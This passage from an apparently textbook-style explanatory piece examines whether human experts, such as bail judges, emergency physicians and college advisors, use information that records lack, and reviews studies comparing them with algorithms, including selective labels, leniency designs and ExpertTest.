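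Another approach is to test how AI advice affects doctors' decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had critical care physicians choose treatments for sepsis cases and compared their choices with experts' ratings of the options. This can show whether advice moves doctors towards or away from what experts recommend. It doesn't measure patient outcomes, so it can't detect an error that the experts share. Experts who rate a written case also lack whatever they would have noticed at the bedside.

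Randomised trials of other decision-support tools show that patient outcomes can be measured. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Five of the trials tested AI systems. Eight trials found improvements in the process of care, such as noticing earlier that a patient was getting worse. Only two found lower mortality, one using a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system.

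Scientific American reports that about 2,000 health care providers used another warning tool, TREWS, at five hospital sites in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The results suggested earlier diagnosis of sepsis and fewer deaths. But a tool like this only flags patients, and a doctor who can see how frail the patient is still chooses the treatment. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a system could choose the treatment from the record alone.

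## Bail decisions and outcomes seen only for released defendants

Bail records are missing more outcomes than hospital records, which show whether each patient lived or died, whatever treatment the doctor chose. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to predict *pretrial misconduct*, which usually means missing a court date or getting arrested again. In New York City, the prediction is about missed court dates, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the court learns whether a prediction was right only when the judge releases the defendant.

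*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty this creates. A *label* is the outcome a system learns to predict. Labels are *selective* when the record contains them only for cases where the decision-maker chose a particular action.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge sees that 60 of them have relatives present and 40 are alone. She releases the 60 and jails the 40, and six of the 60 later miss a court date. An algorithm trained on these files estimates a 10% risk for all 100 defendants. The record would be the same whether the 40 in jail also had a risk of 10%, because the presence of relatives is unrelated to reliability, or had a risk of, say, 40%, because it is a real sign of reliability.

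| | Relatives are a real sign | Relatives mean nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dates among the 60 whom the judge released | 6 | 6 |
| Missed dates if she had released the other 40 | 16 | 4 |
| Algorithm's prediction if everyone goes home | 10 | 10 |
| Actual missed dates if everyone goes home | 22 | 10 |

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in real bail decisions, a judge may set an amount of money, and a defendant who can't raise it may stay in jail. Whether the record contains an outcome for that defendant then depends on their family's savings as well as on what the judge noticed.

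### What a more lenient judge reveals

Suppose a second judge receives 100 defendants just like the first judge's and releases 90 of them, the 60 with relatives and 30 of those without. If relatives are a real sign, 6 of the 60 and 12 of the 30 miss a court date, for an overall rate of 20%. If relatives mean nothing, nine of the 90 do, or 10%. Comparing two judges with similar caseloads can therefore distinguish between possibilities that look identical in one judge's record. If courtroom cues are useful, then among defendants whose files look alike, those whom lenient judges release should misbehave more often than those whom strict judges release.

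Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency to compare judges with an algorithm. Their method, *contraction*, has four steps. Suppose the files now differ. The lenient judge still releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100.

1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The record has an outcome for all of them.
2. Have the algorithm rank the 90 by risk, using only their files.
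3. Remove the riskiest ten, which leaves 80, the stricter judge's number.
4. Count the missed court dates among these 80 and compare them with those among the stricter judge's 80.

Suppose 18 of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released missed a court date, and five of those 18 are among the ten the algorithm would jail. That leaves 13 who missed a date among the remaining 80. If 15 of the stricter judge's 80 missed a date, the algorithm did better by two. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because everyone in both groups of 80 was released.

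The comparison relies on assumptions that *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual, states for all methods of this kind. Assignment to decision-makers must be random, and it must affect outcomes only through the decision. The second condition fails if one judge's released defendants receive more supervision or drug treatment than another's.

Contraction also can't evaluate releasing more people than the lenient judge did. The ten people she jailed stay in jail in every comparison, so if she chose them because of something she saw in court, the algorithm's score benefits from what she saw. This matters less when she jails fewer people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic, and D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with more rigorous methods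 for selective labels.

If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges cannot supply the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the outcome that the experts' agreement suggests they expected. This is sensible when their agreement reflects knowledge, but when it reflects a shared prejudice, the algorithm learns to reproduce that prejudice.

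### The New York simulations

The same research team applied these ideas to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They grouped judges by leniency and found that stricter judges did not simply jail the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges would release. An algorithm that started from the lenient judges' releases and jailed the same number of additional people could have prevented more misconduct than the stricter judges did.

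Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated replacing the judges' ranking of defendants with the algorithm's. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail. Alternatively, the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, but they also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. They could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

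Contraction alone can't produce these figures, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes from the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. If judges jailed people for good reasons that are missing from the files, the true gains would be smaller. The comparison between lenient and strict judges makes a large error of this kind less likely, but it can't rule one out for defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

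### Judges compared with a model of themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. This *predicted judge* ranks defendants by how likely judges are to release someone with the same file, then releases the same share of defendants as the judges do. It reproduces the judges' usual decisions without information about what they see in the courtroom. If judges depart from those usual decisions because they notice something useful, they should do better than the predicted judge, but they did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that whatever moves judges away from their usual decisions, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, adds more error than information.

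The inference is sound for the departures as a whole, but some of them could still be well founded. Suppose the predicted judge releases people with a 10% risk of missing a court date and jails people with a 30% risk. Each time a real judge jails one of the first group and releases one of the second on a whim, the expected number of missed dates rises by 0.2. But suppose a quarter of these swaps follow a real cue, and in those cases the apparently safe defendant has a 50% risk and the apparently risky one 5%. Each of those swaps prevents an expected 0.45 missed dates. Over 100 swaps, the judge prevents 25 × 0.45 = 11.25 missed dates and adds 75 × 0.2 = 15, so she does worse than the predicted judge even though a quarter of her departures were well founded.

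*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) looks for hidden cues in another way. It uses different judges' records to estimate the share of defendants who would miss court under a simple release rule. The more often a judge agrees with the rule, the more the estimate relies on outcomes that actually happened, and the less it relies on filling in what would have happened. If hidden cues were important, the estimates should vary with the rate of agreement, but they stayed at about 12–14%, including for judges who agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases. This suggests that hidden cues matter little for the average result, though it is less informative about an individual judge who reads people unusually well.

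### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there receive a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The algorithm recommends jail only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges can override it for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

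The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges were assigned close to randomly within each shift and period. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overrides the score only because she prefers to release more people would then do exactly as well as the algorithm, so any difference comes from ranking defendants differently.

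To find the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers needed outcomes for people whom it would have released but the judges jailed. They took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted, for each judge, the share she released against the misconduct rate among the defendants she released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to where a judge would release everyone. Many judges already release nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line often needs only a short extension.

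Angelova and colleagues (2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) estimate that 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better. On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raise the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges do worse than they would by choosing at random whom to release.

The last result depends heavily on the line. The average misconduct rate among people whom the judges released was 15.9%, and the line implies 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the people they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%:

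(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9

That would mean the judges were jailing the safer defendants. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two points higher, the jailed group's rate would be about 21%, and the judges would be jailing the riskier defendants. The share of judges who do worse than random is also imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is firmer. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that point, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse. Without using differences between judges, they could only place the share between 0% and 98%.

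One result does not depend on extrapolation. If judges jailed the riskiest people first, the misconduct rate among released defendants should rise with the share a judge releases. In the example with relatives, it rose by ten points as the share went from 60% to 90%, a slope of about 0.33. Among the 62 judges, the slope was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.08. A few of the judges could still be skilled, especially if some of those are lenient, but the slope is hard to reconcile with judges generally reading defendants well.

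The 10% who beat the algorithm are about six judges. The standard error is six percentage points, so the true share could also be zero. The estimate falls to 5% against a more sophisticated algorithm trained on the same inputs.

### What separates the better judges

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. They defined "high-skill" generously, including any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. On average, though, the high-skill judges did better than the algorithm by 1.5 points, while the low-skill judges did worse by 3.5 points.

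The high-skill and low-skill judges use the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, and they override it about equally often and for defendants with similar files. When Angelova and colleagues built a predicted judge for each group, the two models performed almost identically. But the high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The New York comparison could not have shown this difference because it averaged over judges.

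This comparison is partly circular, because if the two models perform alike and the groups are defined by performance, one group will tend to beat its model and the other to fall short. Still, the differences seem to last. To check that they weren't luck, Angelova and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each judge's cases. When the first half predicted that a judge would do one point worse than the algorithm, the judge did 0.69 points worse in the second half, with a standard error of 0.27.

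It is less clear whether high-skill judges get better results because they notice more. They also set different release conditions. At the same risk score, they are 9.3 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to require drug or alcohol measures and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges are 9.9 points more likely to demand money. If supervision prevents misconduct, a judge could get better results without predicting behaviour more accurately. Angelova and colleagues present the conditions as a use of private information, which may be right, since a judge has to recognise an addiction before ordering treatment. But their method treats release as a single action, so it can't distinguish better predictions from better release conditions.

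The low-skill judges also respond to events that contain almost no information about the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied hearings held after a judge handled the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by ten points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released did not measurably improve.

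Judges see a defendant's race, which the algorithm does not use. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York to estimate average misconduct risk by race. They found that differences in risk explain only about one-third of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants. A cue can therefore strongly affect decisions without being an equally strong guide to behaviour.

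In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to demographic factors, mainly race. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported. Experience, party and gender did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that was the only significant result among several characteristics.

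These judges generally decide before the hearing, from the written report. The defendant then appears by video from jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks nothing. The study is therefore a good test of how well judges override a risk score, but a poor test of how well they read unrecorded cues such as a defendant's facial expression. Most of the "private information" is on paper, including whether the defendant is homeless, has a telephone number, or worries the officer who wrote the report. When Angelova and colleagues coded these items and added them to the models that predict judges' decisions, the models explained only 1.0 points of the low-skill group's 3.5-point shortfall, compared with 0.7 without them. The rest could come from mood, details that the coding missed or the conditions of release.

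### Mistakes that no hidden cue could explain

All these comparisons assume that researchers know what judges want. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives a test that makes weaker assumptions. The test works whatever private information the judge has, and researchers need not know how she weighs misconduct against jailing someone unnecessarily. They only need two groups of defendants who differ in risk but for whom she would weigh the two in the same way.

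Let τ be the highest risk at which the judge will still release a defendant from either group. If her predictions are accurate on average, then in every group

misconduct rate of those she releases ≤ τ ≤ misconduct rate of those she jails, had she released them

A courtroom cue can change whom the judge releases, but it can't reverse these inequalities. Suppose she releases half of the defendants who have missed court dates before, and 40% of those released miss another. Her τ must then be at least 40%. Among defendants with no missed dates, she releases 80%, and 10% of those released miss one. The 20% she jails should have an average risk of at least τ, and therefore at least 40%.

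Nobody observes that risk, but another judge can limit it. Suppose a more lenient judge with similar cases releases 95% of the second group, and 11% of those miss court. Even if everyone she jails would have done so, the risk for the whole group is at most

0.95 × 11% + 0.05 × 100% = 15.45%

The first judge's releases account for 0.80 × 10% = 8 points of this. That leaves 7.45 points for the 20% she jailed, so their average risk is at most 37%. Yet she releases other people whose average risk is 40%. No hidden cue can make that consistent with accurate predictions, although it could be a deliberate choice if she minds misconduct less in the 40% group.

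Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the published estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct risk, given defendants' characteristics. The figure is a minimum because the test assumes that every missing outcome favors the judge, so it may miss mistakes by the other 80%. This assumption, along with the difference in cities and outcomes, helps explain why the figure is so much lower than Angelova and colleagues' 90%.

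A judge who fails the test may still have useful courtroom impressions. She could read defendants well but badly misjudge what a history of missed court dates implies. Failing shows that private information can't justify all of her decisions, whereas the predicted-judge comparison measures whether her departures help on balance.

### Beyond bail

Information that the algorithm lacks seems to make most bail judges' decisions worse overall. A minority may use it well, but the best evidence for this comes from one city and can't separate the effect of what these judges notice from the effect of the conditions they impose. None of the studies shows that courtroom cues are useless, because judges can benefit from a few good cues and still make worse decisions overall because they are inconsistent.

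Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other work. Hiring managers who often overrode test recommendations ended up with worse hires, and most of doctors' departures from atrial fibrillation guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because they knew more. In another, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's background.

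The bail results probably apply best to jobs in which someone decides quickly from a file, has little contact with the person and seldom learns how the case turned out. They are weaker evidence about a doctor who examines a child and talks to the mother. The emergency physicians who predicted sepsis better than a model of the recorded data had been at the bedside for 15 minutes, three times as long as most of these bail hearings. A doctor also has to compare how the patient would do with and without treatment, whereas a judge mainly has to predict what would happen after release, because jail itself prevents most misconduct.

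How a judge uses unrecorded cues also determines how far developers can trust an algorithm trained on the defendants she releases. If her departures from what the files predict are mostly random, the people she jails resemble the people she releases with the same files, and the missing outcomes bias the algorithm little. If she is one of the few judges who read defendants well, the algorithm will underestimate the risk of the people she was right to jail.

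## Testing whether experts use information missing from the data

The bail researchers could look for useful courtroom impressions because many judges handled similar cases. Hospitals and colleges often have only past cases, each with its recorded features, the expert's judgement and the outcome. Alur and colleagues devised a test for such data. A doctor who regularly tells apart patients with identical records but different outcomes must have information that the records lack.

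### Two experts with the same error

As the earlier example from Alur and colleagues showed, an expert can be less accurate than a formula and still have information the formula lacks. In that example, the outcome is Y = X + U + noise, and the record contains X but not U. X is equally likely to take any value from −2 to 2, U any value from −1 to 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The best algorithm predicts X, so its errors come from U and the noise. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 1/3 + 1 = 1.33.

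The expert reads X and U only as +1 or −1, depending on their sign, and the expert's error has four sources:

1/3 (crude reading of X) + 1/3 (crude reading of U) + 1 (noise in the outcome) + 1 (the expert's noise) = 2.67

The expert's error of 2.67 is twice the algorithm's, and even the best linear rescaling of the expert's predictions lowers it only to 1.92. Suppose a second expert reads X just as crudely but doesn't perceive U at all. Missing U adds 1/3 to the error, exactly as much as reading U crudely does, so the two experts are equally accurate even though only the first perceives U.

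They differ among cases with the same X. There, the predictions of the expert who perceives U tend to rise and fall with the outcome, and the other expert's predictions vary at random. If Ŷ stands for the expert's judgement, the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In words, once we know the recorded features, the expert's judgement contains no further information about the outcome.

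### Swapping judgements within pairs

The test, called *ExpertTest*, has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes in these pairs, or use another measure of error.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements and leave the features and outcomes alone. Count the mistakes again, and repeat the whole procedure many times, say 1,000.
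4. Find the share of shuffled datasets with fewer mistakes than the real one, deciding ties by a coin toss. This share, plus a small correction for the limited number of shuffles, is the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true and the features in each pair match exactly, the swapped arrangement was as likely as the real one, so the real data should look like typical shuffled data.

Suppose a doctor sees four pairs of feverish children, and the two children in each pair have identical charts. In each pair, only one child has a serious infection, and the doctor refers that child to hospital and sends the other home. Swapping the two decisions in any pair would create two mistakes, because the seriously ill child would go home and the other would go to hospital.

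| Pairs swapped | Number of ways | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |

None of the 16 equally likely arrangements gives fewer mistakes than the doctor made, and one gives the same number. Counting that tie as half gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 3%. But a doctor who guessed would be right in all four pairs one time in 16, or about 6%, so with so few pairs the rule for ties makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the doctor had been wrong in one pair, one arrangement would give fewer mistakes and four would tie, for a p-value of 3/16, or about 19%. Pairs in which both children have the same outcome, or the doctor treats both alike, don't affect the p-value because a swap doesn't change the number of mistakes.

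In a simulation of the example with X and U, using 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the expert's use of U 94% of the time at the 5% level. When the researchers matched cases on U as well, so that the expert had no extra information, the test rejected the null hypothesis 3% of the time.

### Emergency patients with bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23, uses nine items to estimate a patient's risk, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and liver disease. Under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely be sent home.

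The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then had an adverse outcome. Adverse outcomes were an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days and, for patients who had gone home, readmission within 30 days. About 42% of patients had at least one.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
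|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians' decisions were correct less often than the score's. But the physicians were clearly trying to avoid sending home anyone in danger, and the most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

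The researchers matched patients on the nine items, grouping the blood tests, blood pressure and pulse into the score's bands. The two middle columns below count only the pairs with different outcomes in which the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home.

| Pairs | Physicians admitted the right patient | Physicians admitted the wrong patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
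| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, but the physicians were right in 42 of them. Their caution doesn't explain this result, because each informative swap either adds one missed case and one needless admission or removes one of each. The p-value is therefore the same however much worse a missed case is than a needless admission.

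The result concerns only the nine items, not everything in the hospital's files. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them. A physician can ask about them, but many charts also list them, so an algorithm with the full chart might have some of the information the physicians had. Some of the physicians' advantage could also have come from the exact measurements behind the bands. When the researchers matched on exact values instead, the physicians were right in 36 informative pairs and wrong in 6, but none of the 1,000 pairs matched perfectly.

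### What a rejection proves

Imperfect matches can produce a false rejection. If one patient in a pair has slightly lower blood pressure, that patient is a little more likely both to be admitted and to need a procedure. The physician then seems to have hidden information when the reason is in the chart. Alur and colleagues prove that, at significance level α with L pairs and K shuffles,

chance of a false rejection ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

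where ε measures the worst mismatch, as the distance between ½ and the correct probability of a swap. Even a tiny ε matters when there are many pairs. If ε is 0.001 and there are 100 pairs, the middle term is 9.5 percentage points. In one simulation, the expert knew nothing beyond three recorded features. When the researchers paired up all 500 cases, including poor matches, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in every run. The bleeding study avoids this problem up to 1,000 pairs, which all match exactly on the nine items. At 1,808 pairs, 265 do not.

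Exact matches are rare when a record has many features. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look alike to a chosen class of models. Within a group S, every model f in the class must be nearly useless for predicting the outcome:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, and α is a small tolerance. If the expert's judgements still vary with the outcome within a group, they add information about the outcome that the models don't provide.

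Experts can also improve on an algorithm's predictions without having extra information. Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms reported a partly or fully collapsed lung in the same 148 patients. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those without a collapse and still identified 84% of those with one. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so they must have interpreted the images differently from the algorithms. The correct answers came from a vote of five other radiologists, so shared habits of reading X-rays could also explain part of the advantage.

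Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used this method to study the bleeding patients again. They divided the patients into seven groups so that, within each group, decision trees of up to three levels should be of little help in predicting outcomes. Physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the predictions for 724 held-out patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. The decisions were yes-or-no, and 86% were "yes", so they can reveal only a little of what a physician has noticed. An expert can thus have real information that hardly improves predictions on average. Whether that information would change the best action for a patient is a separate question.

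A rejection is also hard to interpret when the decision affects the outcome. Suppose physicians admitted one patient at random from each pair with identical data, and 30% of admitted patients then had a procedure while 10% of those sent home came back. Among pairs in which only one patient had either event, it would be the admitted patient almost four times as often as the one sent home (0.3 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.7). The test would soon reject, even though the physicians used no hidden information.

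Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and that the hospitals' records include readmissions. These safeguards help, but a patient at home can't have an urgent hospital procedure, and the data omit patients who went to a hospital outside the system. Both facts make decisions to send patients home look better than they were. For this bias to explain the whole ratio of 42 to 2, the rates would have to be something like 30% and 2%. That would be a large effect, but it can't be ruled out, because the accuracy figures imply that only a few per cent of the patients sent home had a recorded adverse outcome. The study is good evidence that physicians noticed something beyond the nine items, though it is probably less conclusive than its p-values suggest.

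### When the test finds nothing

The bleeding study also shows that a failure to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that physicians lack expertise. The test found no significant evidence of expertise with 100 pairs (p = 0.061), but found strong evidence for the same physicians with 500 pairs (p < 0.001).

In further simulations, Alur and colleagues measured how good an expert must be for the test to succeed 80% of the time. The recorded features did not help predict the outcome, and every pair contained one case with each outcome. With 25 pairs drawn from 200 cases, the expert had to be right in about 75% of pairs. With 150 pairs drawn from 1,200 cases, about 60% was enough. Real data are less favourable because the two cases in most pairs have the same outcome or receive the same decision.

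For rare outcomes, the test can have almost no power. In the Flemish study, doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six low-risk children who turned out to have serious infections. If each of the six were paired with a healthy child with the same chart, probably only two pairs would be informative. Guessing would get both pairs right a quarter of the time, so the test couldn't reject the null hypothesis even though the gut feeling was informative. Methods that use all the healthy children would have more power. One is to predict the outcome from the record with and without the expert's judgement and compare the errors on new cases, but this requires a good model of the record.

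Successful treatment can also hide expertise. If the hospital cures the sicker patient in a pair, both patients recover and the pair contributes nothing to the test.

### From predictions to interventions

College advisors are supposed to change outcomes, so the original test doesn't fit them. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted it to a randomised trial at Georgia State University. Of 1,037 students who entered in 2016, 520 received intensive advising supported by software that flags at-risk students. After four years their average grade was 0.16 points higher than the control group's, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. The advisors logged 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule.

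One advisor learned that a student's health condition made long walks difficult and planned a schedule with nearby classrooms. Schechtman and colleagues call an intervention like this *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's outcome.
- The advisor chose it because of something that the algorithm doesn't observe.
- It helps students with that characteristic more than it helps others.

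They then test whether the intervention A and the outcome Y are related among students with the same record X. A relationship alone does not show that experts are targeting the intervention. Suppose advisors give advice to half of a group of similar students, and 70% of the advised students then get high grades, compared with 40% of the others. At least three situations would produce these figures.

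| Situation | Chance of high grades for advised students, without and with advice | Chance for the other students, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice helps everyone, and advisors choose students at random | 40%, 70% | 40%, 70% |
| Advice does nothing, and advisors choose motivated students | 70%, 70% | 40%, 40% |
| Advice helps students with a particular problem, and advisors recognise them | 40%, 70% | 40%, 40% |

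Only the last is expert targeting. Schechtman and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no analysis of X, A and Y alone can identify expert targeting.

They also prove that a relationship is necessary, provided that effects don't cancel exactly. Suppose the advised students would have had a 20% chance of high grades, and good advice raises it to the 40% that everyone else has. Both groups then have the same chance of high grades, so the test finds no relationship. Exact cancellation is rare, as they say, but advisors who help struggling students catch up are trying to close the gap between the groups, and a small remaining difference is hard to detect.

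The analysis covered 424 students. Because advisors may help students who then still do worse than average, the researchers tested for both positive and negative relationships. After correction for the number of tests, five interventions were significant:

| Intervention | Outcome | Direction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | High grades that term | Positive | 0.040 |
| Ask the student to make an appointment | High grades that term | Negative | 0.040 |
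| Correct the schedule | High grades that term | Negative | 0.050 |
| Warn about slow progress | High grades that term | Negative | 0.050 |
| Recommend a schedule | Staying enrolled | Positive | 0.040 |

No first-year intervention significantly predicted graduation or enrolment four years later.

The negative results don't mean that advisors harmed students. The trial found that the programme helped overall, and the advisors' notes describe students who were missing appointments, struggling in courses or without a permanent home. But the trial randomised the whole programme, not each intervention, so it can't show that every intervention helped. The notes also suggest a competing explanation for the schedule recommendations. Students often asked for advice about next term's courses, and a student who asks is probably planning to stay.

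Another problem is the choice of X. The researchers matched students on the current semester and on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and family finances. They left out each term's college grades, which the university also had. An advisor who warned a student after a bad semester could therefore appear to have information that the record lacked. Other cues could easily be added to the record. Of 166 reasons that the researchers counted in the notes for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, often a missed appointment. Software can log missed appointments, but a student's fear of a maths course is harder to capture.

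The five significant types make up 67% of all logged interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds were plausibly targeted using expertise. That is best read as an upper limit for those types, since it counts every schedule recommendation, including routine ones. The notes are better evidence because they show that advisors used personal circumstances to decide what to do, although they can't show how much those choices improved outcomes.

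### Comparing records with randomised trials

A randomised trial can also reveal that a missing cue has distorted the treatment effect estimated from records. A trial assigns treatment at random, so doctors' impressions can't influence who receives it. If the records and the trial show clearly different effects for similar patients, a hidden confounder is a likely reason.

In the earlier example of the drug that doctors gave mainly to frail patients, the records suggested that it lowered survival by 21.5 percentage points, while its true average effect was a gain of 12.5 points. Suppose a trial with 200 patients in each group finds that gain exactly, and the records cover 2,000 patients. The standard errors are about 4.5 points for the trial and 1.9 for the records, so

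z = (−21.5 − 12.5) / √(4.5² + 1.9²) ≈ −7

A gap of seven standard errors is far too large to be chance.

*Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) describes several tests of this kind. Some compare average effects, and others compare effects within groups of similar patients, which can expose biases that cancel out in the average. According to the paper, with enough data all of these tests reject any study with even negligible confounding, and they don't measure how strong the confounding is. Half a percentage point of bias would rarely change a treatment decision, but in a large enough dataset it would be highly statistically significant.

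A discrepancy can have other causes. Trials often exclude very ill patients, and hospitals may give a drug later or at a different dose than the trial did. Agreement also doesn't prove that doctors saw nothing beyond the chart, since not every unrecorded cue is a confounder.

### When doctors order tests

Sometimes the record indirectly reflects an expert's impression. For example, a doctor who is worried about a patient may order a blood test in the middle of the night, so the time of the order is informative whatever the result.

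Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 272 types of laboratory test, they compared how well a test's result and the timing of its order predicted whether the patient was alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, where possible, the time since the previous test of the same type. The models adjusted for age, sex and race.

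Merely having a test on file predicted survival for 233 of the 272 types. For 211 of these it went with lower survival, and for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other check-up tests, with higher survival. White blood cell counts show how much the timing can matter:

| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
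| Abnormally high, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |

Among patients with two consecutive tests, timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 types of test where at least one of the two helped. The interval between tests was often the best predictor. With a single test, timing and results did about equally well. The best single predictor was the result, or a flag marking it as abnormal, for 126 of 248 types, and the hour or day of the test for 118.

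Agniel and colleagues conclude that a 4 am order captures the physician's experience, intuition and assessment of the patient. That is probably true of some orders, but staff usually collect samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, according to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A 4 am test may therefore show only that the patient was already in hospital, which is already in the record. Agniel and colleagues found that inpatient status explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour and survival. Their models also left out diagnoses and medication, so the timing may partly stand in for illnesses listed in the record. To isolate the doctor's impression, an analyst would need to compare patients who also match on inpatient status, diagnoses and medication, as ExpertTest does with the nine items.

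The amount of data on a patient also depends on how ill they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale of physical health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. A developer who keeps only the records of patients with plenty of data will therefore train a system mostly on sick people.

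Including the timing of orders in X gives a system part of what the doctor noticed, which may improve its predictions. But the hour of a blood test doesn't affect survival, and it helps predict survival only while doctors' worries influence when they order tests. If the system takes over the ordering, or the hospital starts testing everyone at 4 am, the timing will no longer reflect a doctor's worry about a patient.

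## Bounds, instruments and proxies for an unrecorded cue

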